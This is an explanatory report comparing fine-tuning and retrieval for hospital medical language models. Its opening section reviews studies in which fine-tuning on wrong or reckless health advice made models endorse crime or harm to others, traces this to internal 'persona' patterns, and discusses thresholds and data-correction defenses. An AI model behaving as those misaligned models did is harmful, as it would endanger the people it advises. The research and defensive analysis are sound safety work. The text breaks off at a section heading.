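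Wang and colleagues at OpenAI ran the most detailed experiments on health advice. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 health questions, each with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on each kind of answer and tested it on 44 prompts, about three-quarters of which were not about health. Training on the correct answers caused no misalignment, but training on the wrong ones made the model endorse crime or harm to others. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones, which is worrying because reviewers find them harder to spot.

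The researchers explain the result with patterns inside the model that they call personas. GPT-4o's pretraining text includes many unpleasant characters. Strengthening the pattern for such a character makes bad advice more probable, which lowers the training loss, but it also changes what the model writes about other subjects. Strengthening one such pattern directly in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers without fine-tuning. Weakening the pattern in the misaligned models made them behave better.

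Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on a mix of correct and subtly wrong health answers caused mild misalignment when 25% of the answers were wrong. At 5%, the model still passed the behavioral test, but the internal pattern linked to misalignment was already more active.

Other experiments suggest that the threshold depends on the model. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports negligible misalignment in two small models, with 8 and 9 billion weights, after training on half bad medical advice and half ordinary chat. Their small size probably explains part of this. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 models on reckless medical advice. All 12 became misaligned, and the damage tended to be greater in larger models (correlation 0.90). Their test questions cover harm and safety, which overlap with the training content, so some of the failures may just repeat the bad medical advice.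 On a separate test of truthfulness, 7 of the 12 got worse.

Neither stopping training early nor changing the pretraining data worked as a defense against misalignment with medical data. Schreiber and Goldstein argue that early stopping usually prevents misalignment, and it often did with insecure code. With medical advice, however, misalignment appeared after the models had learned about 39% of the task, and no model could reach 90% without becoming misaligned. All four models in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) became misaligned after training on bad medical advice, including one that had behaved better beforehand because of its pretraining.

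Ordinary mistakes may be less harmful than these experiments suggest, because the researchers deliberately had models write the bad advice. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o on flawed material from people, including incorrect mathematics and insecure code. After they excluded models whose answers had become garbled, misalignment was below 1% and the persona pattern was not very active. None of that material was medical, so the results are only indirect evidence about a hospital's unintentional errors.

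### What a check of the case set should cover

For a hospital with a case set, the share of wrong or reckless answers matters more than whether there are any. Physicians found a problem with the diagnosis in about 8% of a sample of Wu and colleagues' case reports. That share is below the 25% at which GPT-4o misbehaved but above the 5% at which its internal pattern changed. The errors were also faulty inferences rather than reckless advice, so they probably carry less risk. HealthCareMagic-100k is a bigger concern because it contains many risky replies, although the middle of GPT-5.6 Sol's five ratings means only insufficient caution. It isn't known whether this data changes a model's behavior outside medicine, because Shi and colleagues tested their models only on medical questions.

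Reviewers who find a bad answer in the training data should probably correct it instead of deleting the case. In *Correct, Don't Delete*, Epifano (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on a mixture of bad medical advice and harmless chat. Replacing a quarter of the bad examples with correct answers to the same questions cut misalignment by about a third and improved answers to new medical questions. Deleting the same examples had little measurable effect. Paraphrasing them without fixing the advice didn't clearly help either, so the benefit seems to come from the correct content. This is a single researcher's result on one model, but it agrees with an experiment by Wang and colleagues on a GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. After they trained it on correct health advice for 35 steps of four examples each, only 0.5% of its answers were still misaligned.

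Deleting only some of the bad examples also has unpredictable effects. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, trained a model on bad career advice, and 45% of its answers were misaligned. Removing a fifth of the examples at random barely changed that. They also ranked the examples by influence, using a calculation that traces the model's behavior back to its training examples. Removing the most influential fifth lowered the rate to 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. An automatic safety filter could tell bad advice from good almost perfectly, but deleting the examples it rated most harmful made no significant difference. Training on 5% of the bad examples, about 300, produced the full effect. The advice was about cars, careers and education, so the exact numbers may not hold for medicine.

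Given these results, relying on data cleaning alone is risky. A developer also needs to compare the model's answers before and after fine-tuning, both on dangerous medical questions, preferably over several turns, and on ordinary ones it should answer. A few dozen questions about money, work and relationships would help too, because medical benchmarks would not reveal misalignment outside medicine.

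## Retrieving medical documents for each question

Retrieval doesn't change a model's weights, so it can't weaken learned refusals the way fine-tuning can. But it can introduce errors when the search returns the wrong text or the model misreads a relevant passage. How often these errors occur depends on the choices developers make at each step between the doctor's question and the finished prompt.

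### Choosing and cutting up the documents

The developer starts by deciding which documents the system may search. In the studies that Patel and colleagues reviewed, the collections ranged from 96 articles to 30 million PubMed abstracts, and small, carefully chosen ones did better on questions about guidelines. A large collection is more likely to contain the answer, but it also has more passages that look relevant but aren't. In the study that used 30 million abstracts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more accurate on 2,000 hospital cases without the abstracts.

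Most guidelines are too long to paste into every prompt, so software cuts them into passages. Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, cut a 156-page German guideline on oral cancer into passages of about 400 tokens. Each passage repeated 64 tokens of the previous passage, so that a short rule at a boundary would usually appear whole in at least one passage.

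Splitting documents into passages at the wrong points can cancel the benefit of retrieval. If one passage of a hospital's guideline recommends nitrofurantoin for bladder infections and the next begins "unless kidney function is poor", a model given only the first could recommend the wrong drug for a patient with poor kidney function. Sultana, Moosa and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Retrieval Pipeline Design for Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question Answering*, found in early tests that fixed-length passages were about as useful as no retrieval. They switched to passages that ended with a full sentence and stayed within one textbook section.

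### Searching by words and by meaning

The usual method of keyword search is BM25, which scores a passage $p$ by the words it shares with the question $q$:

$$\text{score}(q,p)=\sum_{t\in q} w_t\,\frac{f_t\,(k_1+1)}{f_t+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|p|}{L}\right)}.$$

Here $f_t$ is the number of times the word $t$ occurs in the passage, $|p|$ is the passage's length and $L$ is the average length. The weight $w_t$ is larger for rare words, so "warfarin" counts for more than "patient". The developer sets $k_1$ and $b$. Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues set them to 0.9 and 0.4 in *When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (2026). With those values, a word that occurs once in a passage of average length adds 1.00 times its weight, and a word that occurs ten times adds only 1.74 times. A passage that mentions warfarin and cystitis once each can therefore score higher than one that repeats "warfarin" ten times.

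BM25 misses a passage that says "blood thinner" or "anticoagulant" when the question says "warfarin". Search by meaning avoids this problem by using an embedding model, which turns each passage into a long list of numbers and gives similar lists to passages with similar meanings. The software computes these lists in advance, computes one for the question when it arrives, and picks the passages whose lists are closest to the question's. However, the search may confuse passages that have a lot in common, such as those about two different antibiotics.

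The wording of the question matters for both methods. Sultana and colleagues had the language model rewrite each exam case as a search query of 8 to 12 words. A long story about a boy whose asthma gets worse in spring became "allergic asthma pollen exposure Th2 IL-4 IgE class switching mediator". This query matches textbook language much better than the story, but the exam question asked which mediator was involved, and the query already names one (IL-4). If the model guesses wrong, it will search for support for the wrong answer. Sultana and colleagues reduced this risk by also searching with the original question.

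### Merging two ranked lists

Many systems run both searches and combine the results. The raw scores aren't comparable, because BM25 scores have no fixed upper limit and similarity scores usually lie between 0 and 1. Reciprocal rank fusion therefore uses only each passage's rank in the two lists. A passage gets $1/(60+\text{rank})$ from each list, and the software adds these values.

Suppose the doctor asks whether trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole is safe for the woman on warfarin, and the two searches rank three invented passages as follows.

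| Passage | Rank by keywords | Rank by meaning | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning that the antibiotic increases warfarin's effect | 3 | 2 | 1/63 + 1/62 = 0.0320 |
| Doses of the antibiotic for children's ear infections | 1 | 25 | 1/61 + 1/85 = 0.0282 |
| Nitrofurantoin is unsuitable when kidney function is poor | 30 | 8 | 1/90 + 1/68 = 0.0258 |

The warning comes first because both searches ranked it near the top. The keyword search ranked the passage on children's doses first, probably because it repeats the drug's name, but the search by meaning ranked it far down. The constant 60 keeps one first-place ranking from deciding the result. Without it, the passage on children's doses would score 1/1 + 1/25 = 1.04 and beat the warning, which would score 1/3 + 1/2 = 0.83.

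The doctor needs the passage on nitrofurantoin, but it ranks last. If the system passed on only the top two passages, the model would receive information about children's ear infections but not about the kidneys. A rewritten query such as "cystitis antibiotic choice warfarin renal impairment" would probably move the nitrofurantoin passage up.

### Reranking and the prompt

A reranker is a second model that takes the question and one passage together and scores how well they match. This is more accurate than comparing two lists of numbers but too slow for a whole collection, so the reranker scores only the best candidates. Vollmer and colleagues reranked 20 passages and kept five. Sultana and colleagues reranked up to 150 and kept six, with a limit of 1,200 tokens, because longer prompts seemed to lower accuracy. The software then puts the remaining passages before the question, usually with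 an instruction to use them.

Sultana and colleagues tested how each step affected accuracy on the 1,273 MedQA test questions. They mainly used Med42, a medically fine-tuned version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, and retrieved from medical textbooks. Accuracy was 55.5% without retrieval, 59.1% with search by meaning, 60.0% with query rewriting added and 60.5% with reranking as well. Search by meaning added about 45 correct answers. Query rewriting and reranking together added 18, which could be due to chance. Adding keyword search to the full system and merging the two lists of results didn't help, with accuracy at 59.3%.

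The same model scored 59.7% when asked to reason step by step without documents. On this exam, retrieval therefore helped about as much as step-by-step prompting and took about a quarter of the computing time.

### Guidelines that contain the answer

The largest gains come from tests in which the searchable documents contain the answers. *Performance of Large Language Models on the Acute Coronary Syndrome Guidelines* reports such a test with 38 questions about heart attacks and related emergencies. When the models could search the European guideline, ChatGPT-4o's accuracy rose from 71.1% to 92.1%, and that of DeepSeek R1, an open reasoning model, rose from 78.9% to 94.7%. These gains amount to eight and six more correct answers. The rise for ChatGPT-4o is unlikely to be chance (P = 0.017), but its size is uncertain with so few questions. The grading may also favor a model that has just read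 the guideline, because software scored the answers by their similarity to it.

Wada, Tanaka and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-augmented generation elevates local LLM quality in radiology contrast media consultation*, tested a language model's advice on contrast agents, the iodine-based fluids that make blood vessels and organs visible on a CT scan. They wrote 100 synthetic cases and gave them to Llama 3.2-11B, a small model that a hospital can run on its own computers. A radiologist who didn't know which system had written each answer found hallucinations in 8% of the plain model's answers and in none of the answers with retrieval. For a three-year-old weighing 15 kg, the plain model suggested 5 to 10 mL of contrast agent in total. With retrieval, it suggested 22.5 to 30 mL, based on the child's weight.

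The drop from 8 errors to 0 is probably real, but zero errors in 100 cases is compatible with a true error rate of about 3%. Only one radiologist did the ranking and counted the errors. Three small commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also made no such errors, without any documents. Even with retrieval, Llama ranked slightly below the weakest of them. Retrieval here mostly compensated for a weak model's shortcomings, which is still useful to a hospital that can't send patient data to an outside company.

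Retrieval also improves scores when the questions don't come from the searchable documents, but by less. *Feasibility of retrieval-augmented generation for large language models with Japanese input* describes a system that searched 32 Japanese textbooks and guidelines on radiotherapy. With this system, ChatGPT-4o's score rose from 77.0% to 84.6% on the national examination for medical physicists and from 74.9% to 82.1% on the one for radiologists.

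Some reported gains from retrieval also involve a change of model. *A multi-query, multimodal, receiver-augmented solution to extract contemporary cardiology guideline information* reports that a retrieval system scored 73.5% on 306 cardiology questions and GPT-4 scored 62.3%, but the system combined several models, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of retrieval. In *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer’s disease*, a review by Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues (2026), the only retrieval system scored higher for usability than a plain chatbot among 20 caregivers. The system ran on GPT-4 and the chatbot on GPT-3.5, and the change of model alone could explain the higher score.

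### The German oral-cancer guideline

Vollmer and colleagues avoided this problem by asking five models the same 50 questions, once without the guideline and once with passages from it. Claude Sonnet 5, which wasn't one of the five, compared each answer with a reference answer from the guideline. It rated accuracy from 1 to 5 and flagged invented specific details and claims that contradicted the reference or established knowledge.

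| Model | Accuracy without guideline | Accuracy with guideline | Hallucination without | Hallucination with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 3.40 | 4.34 | 36% | 4% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 3.52 | 4.38 | 64% | 4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3.62 | 4.34 | 58% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.08 | 4.44 | 26% | 2% |
| GPT-5 | 4.18 | 4.48 | 28% | 4% |

With retrieval, hallucinations fell from 42% to 4% overall, and they fell in every model. They also fell from 32% to 1% on 25 new questions about the same guideline, and from 40% to 4% on 20 questions about a second guideline, which covers a jawbone disease caused by certain drugs. Answers with retrieval averaged 264 words instead of 484, and longer answers were more likely to contain a hallucination, but the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for length.

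The 42% is less certain than the drop. In an earlier round, three surgeons flagged hallucinations in only 1.3% of Mistral's answers and 5.3% of Qwen3's, while Claude flagged them in 36% and 64%. The surgeons found a higher rate, 7.3%, for a GPT-5 system with access to the guideline. Vollmer and colleagues rely on Claude's counts because the surgeons' ratings turned out not to be blind. The instructions to the models probably raised the rate without the guideline, since they asked for recommendation grades where possible, and a model that hasn't memorized the grades can easily make one up.

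The surgeons weren't supposed to know which answers came from retrieval. The researchers deleted all citations before a second round of ratings, but the surgeons still guessed correctly 98.5% of the time. Claude read the same text and may have shared their preference for answers that sound like the guideline. The best-supported finding is only that a model that can search a guideline makes far fewer false statements about what the guideline says.

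### Ten data sets and small gains

Nourbakhsh and colleagues tested retrieval much more broadly and found little benefit. They used five open general-purpose models with 7 to 72 billion weights, four search methods, four collections of documents and ten sets of medical questions, of which three were multiple-choice and seven asked for free text. Two of the collections were for experts (PubMed abstracts and medical textbooks) and two came from the public (Yahoo Answers and the HealthCareMagic consultations).

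The main measure for the free-text answers was ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that an answer and a reference share in the same order. The largest average gain from retrieval was 1.18 points on a scale of 100, for Llama-3.1-8B with PubMed abstracts. Other measures of similarity to the reference also changed by about a point.

These measures reflect clinical correctness very poorly. If the reference is "Do not give nitrofurantoin", the wrong answer "Give nitrofurantoin" scores 67 because it shares two of the reference's four words in order, while the correct answer "Avoid this antibiotic" scores zero. The models' averages were between 13 and 15, so even their good answers must have shared little wording with the references. A system could become much safer without its score changing. The one clear gain, from 21.65 to 27.43 for Llama-3.1-8B, was on questions whose reference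 answers came from PubMed, so the retrieved abstracts may have supplied the right vocabulary as well as the right facts.

The multiple-choice results measure accuracy, and here retrieval mostly did harm. The table gives the average over the three exam sets.

| Model | No retrieval | PubMed | Textbooks | HealthCareMagic | Yahoo Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 75.7% | 68.6% | 72.3% | 69.5% | 71.2% |
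| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.8% | 80.9% | 80.5% | 77.3% | 79.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.3% | 79.7% | 81.1% | 79.7% | 81.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 86.4% | 86.9% | 83.6% | 82.3% | 86.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 85.6% | 84.3% | 84.9% | 84.6% | 84.0% |

Retrieval lowered accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations, but the scores without retrieval are suspiciously high. Qwen2.5-7B scored 83.7% on MedQA without retrieval, while Ruan and colleagues measured 46.4% for a fine-tuned version of that model, and Sultana and colleagues measured 55.5% for Med42, which is about the same size. Qwen2.5-7B also beat the version with ten times as many weights, which scored 81.9%. Llama-3.1-70B scored ten points higher on MedQA when it retrieved posts from Yahoo Answers than when it retrieved medical textbooks, which is hard to believe.

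The paper doesn't explain how the researchers turned a model's reply into a chosen option. Their instructions asked for detailed clinical answers of up to 300 tokens, so they needed a rule for extracting a choice from the text. A lenient rule, such as accepting any reply that mentions the right option, would produce scores like these, but the paper doesn't confirm that they used one. Memorized test questions are a less likely explanation, because other researchers would then have seen the same high scores. If the rule was lenient, it could hide real gains from retrieval, and the multiple-choice results are weak evidence for or against it.

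### The 18% gain in MedRAG

The best-known evidence for retrieval on medical exams comes from MedRAG, a set of retrieval tools that Xiong and colleagues published in 2024. Nourbakhsh and colleagues report that it raised accuracy by up to 18% over step-by-step prompting without documents. That figure is the best of many results, since Xiong and colleagues tested 41 combinations of documents, search methods and models on five sets of multiple-choice questions. If the 18% is a relative gain, as such figures often are, a model that started at 60% accuracy would have gained about 11 percentage points.

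Most of the models in that test, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B, were weak by today's standards. Nourbakhsh and colleagues argue that their own smaller models better represent what hospitals can afford to run. But those models were also newer, and may have already learned much of what was in the documents during pretraining. Sultana and colleagues measured a gain of five points on MedQA, which lies between the two findings and was measured from a plausible starting score. It is probably the best estimate of how much retrieval helps a small model on exam questions.

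In several other comparisons, retrieval did not help or made results worse. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on antibiotics to prevent heart infections, in which retrieval made no difference to one commercial model and lowered the accuracy of two others. The review by Patel and colleagues includes a study in a German emergency department, where search by meaning introduced formal errors into 23% of the answers and physicians found a model without retrieval the most useful.

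### Errors that retrieval adds

The search can return the wrong passage. In *Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models*, a radiologist judged the retrieved text clinically relevant for only 48 of 104 questions. Text failed if it contained even one off-topic or incorrect statement. Vollmer and colleagues asked questions about a single guideline, and their search returned the right section among the top five passages 92% of the time.

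Even so, DeepSeek's accuracy averaged only 4.44 out of 5 when it used the search, compared with 4.96 when the researchers gave it the right section directly. Missing sections can't explain all of that gap. If each of the 8% of searches that failed had turned a score of 5 into a 1, the average would have dropped by only 0.32. Some of the loss probably came from irrelevant passages beside the right one, or from passages that held only part of the section.

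A model can also fail to use the right passage when the search finds it. Nourbakhsh and colleagues chose 100 research questions from PubMedQA for which every search method had found enough information to answer, as judged by another language model. They ran the test with and without 20 unrelated documents mixed in. The table shows accuracy with keyword search.

| Model | No documents | Relevant passages | Relevant passages plus 20 unrelated documents |
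|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 46% | 51% | 31% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41% | 58% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41% | 38% | 31% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 41% | 66% | 26% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38% | 35% | 25% |

The two Llama models used the passages, but the two Qwen models apparently didn't. Each score is based on 100 questions, so differences of less than about 10 points mean little, but Llama-3.1-70B gained 25. This result doesn't fit well with the researchers' main conclusion that all of these models are limited mainly by how well they use the evidence. The unrelated documents hurt every model, and several scores fell below the 33% expected from guessing among yes, no and maybe. The models may have answered "maybe" more often, or stopped giving usable answers.

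A retrieved passage can also lead a model to disregard something it knew. For example, a search might return a page that recommends nitrofurantoin as the first choice for bladder infections. This advice is correct for most patients, but a model that would have warned about the woman's kidneys may now follow it. Errors of this kind could explain part of the losses on the exam sets. Llama-3.1-8B lost the most with HealthCareMagic, the collection in which Shi and colleagues found many risky replies.

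Finally, an answer may cite a passage that doesn't support it. Vollmer and colleagues checked automatically whether the models' citations led back to the retrieved text. GPT-5's did 89% of the time and Qwen3's only 51%, although Claude found hallucinations in just 4% of the answers from each. Qwen3 was therefore often right without giving the surgeon a usable way to check. The measure also covers only where a citation points, so a model could pass by citing the correct page of the antibiotic guideline for a dose that isn't on it. This kind of error may be the most dangerous in practice, because a busy doctor will often take a reference as proof.

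### Small models and strong ones

An irrelevant passage in the prompt can change a model's answer. Small models seem to be worse at ignoring such passages. In the exam results of Nourbakhsh and colleagues, the three small models lost accuracy with every collection. Mistral-7B got steadily worse once it received more than three passages, while Llama-3.1-70B did best with 25 or more. Larger models were also affected in the test with 20 unrelated documents.

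Retrieving better passages can help small models. Patel and colleagues describe a sleep-medicine study in which retrieval at first lowered the accuracy of Llama-3-8B by 7.1%. Retrieval raised accuracy after the researchers split the source by its table of contents and combined keyword search with search by meaning. Because they made both changes at once, it is unclear how much each contributed.

Strong models can often answer correctly without retrieval, so they have less to gain from it. Patel and colleagues report that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, gained little or nothing from retrieval in a study of radiation oncology. Vollmer and colleagues saw a similar pattern on a scale that stops at 5, where retrieval raised Mistral's score by 0.94 and GPT-5's by 0.30. Part of the difference arises because GPT-5 started at 4.18 and had less room to improve.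 As a share of the possible improvement, the gains were 59% for Mistral and 37% for GPT-5, which is a smaller difference.

How much retrieval helps probably depends more on the type of question than on the strength of the model. A model can reason from general knowledge to a diagnosis, but not to the grade a committee gave a recommendation. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, gained 16 points when it could read the cardiology guideline. On the 25 additional oral-cancer questions, which the researchers took directly from the guideline's recommendations, DeepSeek-V3.2 gained 1.24 points, as much as Mistral.

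### When a guideline changes

Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, tested language models for outdated medical knowledge. They used Cochrane reviews, careful summaries of all the trials on a question, which researchers revise as new trials appear. For 512 questions, the conclusion changed between two versions of the review. In 2011, for example, there was too little evidence to say whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children, but by 2019 the evidence pointed to a small benefit.

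Vladika and colleagues asked eight models whether the evidence supported each claim, refuted it or was insufficient. The models gave the outdated answer 32% to 41% of the time. The two medical models, PMC-LLaMA and BioMistral, did no better, at about 37%. These percentages look worse than they are, because random guessing among the three answers would also give the outdated one a third of the time, and the models did little better than guessing on the current answers. Many answers had changed from "insufficient" to a firm conclusion, so the outdated answer was often incomplete rather than dangerous.

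Other findings strengthen the case that the models' memory is outdated. The models did worse on questions from recent years, including years well before their pretraining ended, and their explanations often referred to old reviews. Vladika and colleagues also searched the public pretraining text of one model, OLMo 2, and found that it mentioned older reviews more often than newer ones, presumably because people have had more time to discuss them online. A newer model may therefore still give the old answer, since its pretraining text may repeat that answer more often than the new one.

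Fine-tuning puts another copy of the hospital's advice in the model, and that copy goes out of date when the guideline changes. If the guideline stops recommending cefalexin, the hospital's pharmacists have to find every training case that mentions the drug, correct the answers and train again. Training an adapter took Shi and colleagues about seven hours, but correcting the cases takes much longer. After each round of training, the hospital should also test again whether the model still refuses the requests it should refuse. Until the model is retrained, it will keep recommending cefalexin in the pharmacists' confident style. Training only on a few corrected cases may not be enough, since Gekhman and colleagues found that models learn new facts slowly.

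With retrieval, a hospital can update the system by replacing one document and rebuilding the index, which may take minutes. Wada and colleagues found that retrieval helped most in cases that depended on a hospital's own rules or a recent change in guidelines. Vladika and colleagues report that adding just the first PubMed search result to the prompt improved the answers to their questions.

When a guideline is updated, someone still has to remove the old version. The two versions share most of their text, so both kinds of search will rank them almost equally, and the model may receive the old rule, the new one or both. A developer can store the publication date with each passage and have the software rank recent ones higher. When a passage contradicts what the model learned in pretraining, which researchers call a knowledge conflict, the model may stick to what it learned.

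A system can also follow its source document faithfully and still give outdated answers. Vollmer and colleagues ran their retrieval tests in July 2026 using an oral-cancer guideline from March 2021. The reference answers came from the same version, so a model that followed an outdated recommendation would have received full marks, and one that mentioned a newer treatment might have been marked as hallucinating.

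## Fine-tuning, retrieval and both tested side by side

A hospital choosing between fine-tuning and retrieval needs a study that tests both in one experiment, because the gains in separate studies aren't directly comparable. Vollmer and colleagues measured what retrieval adds when every question is about one German guideline. Wu and colleagues measured what fine-tuning adds on published case reports. The two studies used different models, questions and graders.

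### The two-by-two design

The usual design tests four systems: a general-purpose model alone, the same model with retrieval, the fine-tuned model alone, and the fine-tuned model with retrieval. Call their accuracies $a_0$, $a_R$, $a_F$ and $a_{FR}$. Fine-tuning alone adds $a_F - a_0$ and retrieval alone adds $a_R - a_0$. The design also measures how the methods combine, through the interaction

$$I = (a_{FR} - a_F) - (a_R - a_0).$$

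$I$ is what retrieval adds to the fine-tuned model minus what it adds to the general one. If $I$ is zero, the gains from fine-tuning and retrieval add up. It is negative if both methods fix the same errors. For example, the pharmacists' cases and the drug labels both include warnings about warfarin, so a model fine-tuned on the cases gains little from the labels. It is positive if fine-tuning makes the model better at using retrieved passages.

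All four systems (the unmodified model, fine-tuning, retrieval and both together) have to be built on the same model. Sultana and colleagues measured 55.9% on MedQA for the general-purpose Gemma 3 and 55.5% for the medical model Med42, both without retrieval. These scores can't isolate the effect of medical training, because Med42 was built from Llama 3 rather than Gemma 3. The prompts have to match too, because changing the instructions can move a score as much as either method does. Using the same questions lets researchers count how many answers each method corrected and how many it made wrong.

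Few medical studies combine the two methods. *Integrating Fine-Tuning and Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Healthcare AI Systems*, a review that searched three databases, found 326 records, of which only seven were included as studies that added retrieval to a fine-tuned model. Some experiments also leave out one of the four systems, which makes it impossible to calculate the interaction between fine-tuning and retrieval.

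### Gemma and MedGemma on 1,273 exam questions

Buskila (2026), in *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, tested two models on the MedQA test set, each with and without retrieval. One was the general-purpose Gemma 3 with 4 billion weights, and the other was MedGemma 4B, which Google made by fine-tuning it. Both were compressed to 4 bits per weight so that a small clinic could run them on its own computer. Each system answered every question three times, and the most common answer counted.

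The documents were the explanations for the training questions in MedMCQA, the Indian entrance exam set. The software found at least one passage for 96% of the questions and put at most three in each prompt.

| | No retrieval | With retrieval | Effect of retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 46.4% | 47.3% | +0.9 points |
| MedGemma 4B | 53.3% | 51.4% | −1.9 points |
| Effect of medical training | +6.8 points | +4.1 points | |

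Fine-tuning and retrieval together scored 2.7 points (35 questions) lower than the sum of their separate effects would predict. A gap that large would occur by chance in about one test in seven, so it is weak evidence that the two methods interfere with each other.

Because all four systems answered the same questions, Buskila could use McNemar's test, which ignores every question on which two systems agree. If one system alone is right on $b$ questions and the other alone on $c$, the statistic is

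$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}.$$

Chance produces a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time.

| Change | Answers fixed | Answers broken | $\chi^2$ | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma to MedGemma | 231 | 144 | 19.7 | below 0.0001 |
| Gemma to Gemma with retrieval | 156 | 145 | 0.3 | 0.56 |
| MedGemma to MedGemma with retrieval | 124 | 148 | 1.9 | 0.16 |
| Gemma to MedGemma, both with retrieval | 191 | 139 | 7.9 | 0.005 |

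MedGemma was right on 231 questions that Gemma got wrong and wrong on 144 that Gemma got right. MedGemma therefore had a net gain of 87 correct answers, but there were 375 questions on which only one of the two models was right.

### Broken answers and lucky guesses

Lucky guesses, rather than forgetting, could explain most of the 144 broken answers, which are almost a quarter of everything Gemma got right. If each model either knows an answer or picks one of the four options at random, Gemma's score implies that it knew about 364 answers and guessed another 227 correctly. MedGemma's score implies that it knew about 480.

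If MedGemma kept everything Gemma knew and the two models guessed independently, MedGemma should miss about 149 questions that Gemma answered correctly and correctly answer about 236 that Gemma missed. Buskila counted 144 and 231. These results are consistent with medical training causing no loss of knowledge, but they don't prove it, because real models don't guess at random. Two related models probably favor many of the same wrong options, so MedGemma would miss fewer of the questions Gemma had guessed correctly. In that case, some of the 144 misses reflect lost knowledge.

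Similarly, adding retrieved passages changed whether Gemma was right on 301 questions, for a net gain of 11 correct answers. Many of a small model's answers are so unstable that almost any change to the prompt or the weights will change some of them.

### What the exam test leaves open

Buskila concludes that a small medical model is a safer investment than a retrieval system. That conclusion is reasonable for exam questions and models of this size, but there are several reasons not to generalize it beyond them.

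The document collection was weak because explanations of Indian exam questions mostly state single facts, while MedQA requires the model to combine a patient's findings. The margin of error for Gemma runs from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 3.5. Sultana and colleagues gained about 5 points on the same exam with medical textbooks and a model twice the size. Like Buskila, Nourbakhsh and colleagues found that the choice of model mattered far more than the choice of search method or documents.

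MedGemma's score is also low, 11 points below the 64.4% that Google reports for it on MedQA. Compression, the unofficial build that Buskila used and the required answer format could each explain part of the gap, and compression may not hurt both models equally. None of the four systems reached the exam's usual 60% pass mark, so none is suitable for advising on patients.

Finally, Google did the training, so the experiment compares two ready-made models. A hospital that fine-tuned Gemma on 5,000 of its own cases would be training on a much smaller scale.

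### Postoperative questions at the Mayo Clinic

In 2026, a team at the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, reported an experiment much closer to that situation in *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Large Language Models for Postoperative Decision Support*. Two clinicians wrote 600 questions and answers about recovery after surgery. The team used 450 of them to train an adapter for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose Google model, and the other 150 as a validation set for choosing settings. The retrieval system searched about 360 pages of patient education material and put 20 passages in each prompt.

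Of the 150 test questions, 100 were routine, 20 described emergencies, and 30 had nothing to do with surgery, so the system was supposed to decline those 30. Three clinicians judged each answer by majority vote, without knowing which system had written it.

| System | Clinical questions right (of 120) | Off-topic questions declined (of 30) | Overall accuracy | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
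| Gemini alone | 102 | 0 | 68.0% | 562 |
| Fine-tuned | 109 | 30 | 92.7% | 105 |
| Retrieval | 110 | 27 | 91.3% | 113 |
| Both | 116 | 30 | 97.3% | 145 |

Fine-tuning seems to add almost 25 points, or 37 more correct answers, but 30 of those are refusals of off-topic questions and only 7 are clinical. The plain Gemini model received only the question, while the other three systems also received instructions with set wording for refusals and emergencies. One extra sentence in the plain model's prompt might well have produced most of the 30 refusals.

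The emergency and off-topic questions were also in the validation set, word for word. The adapter never trained on them, but the team used 50 questions that later appeared in the test to help choose the number of training passes and the search settings. The team acknowledges both problems.

### The clinical questions alone

The 120 clinical questions are the fairer test. Gemini alone answered 85.0% correctly, compared with 90.8% after fine-tuning, 91.7% with retrieval and 96.7% with both. The paper doesn't list how many answers each method corrected and how many it made wrong, but the counts can be inferred from its odds ratios.

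| Change | Answers fixed | Answers broken |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini to fine-tuned | 16 | 9 |
| Gemini to retrieval | 16 | 8 |
| Gemini to both | 17 | 3 |
| Fine-tuned to both | 10 | 3 |
| Retrieval to both | 6 | 0 |

For every two wrong answers that fine-tuning corrected, it made more than one right answer wrong, much as in Buskila's study. With so few questions, the true effect of fine-tuning on clinical accuracy could range from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 14. Only the system that combined fine-tuning with retrieval was significantly better than Gemini alone (P = 0.02, after correcting for six comparisons).

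Fine-tuning added 7 correct answers, retrieval added 8 and the two together added 14, so the two methods apparently fixed mostly different errors. The difference between the hybrid system and either method alone could be due to chance. Some of the clinical gain may come from the instructions, because the 120 questions include the 20 emergencies, for which the adapted systems had a script.

The team wrote the training answers, the searchable documents and the reference answers from the same source materials. A system that had seen those materials was therefore more likely to give the expected advice, even where another hospital would advise differently. A hospital arguably wants this from a discharge assistant, but it makes the result a poor measure of general medical knowledge.

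### Shorter answers and fewer hallucinations

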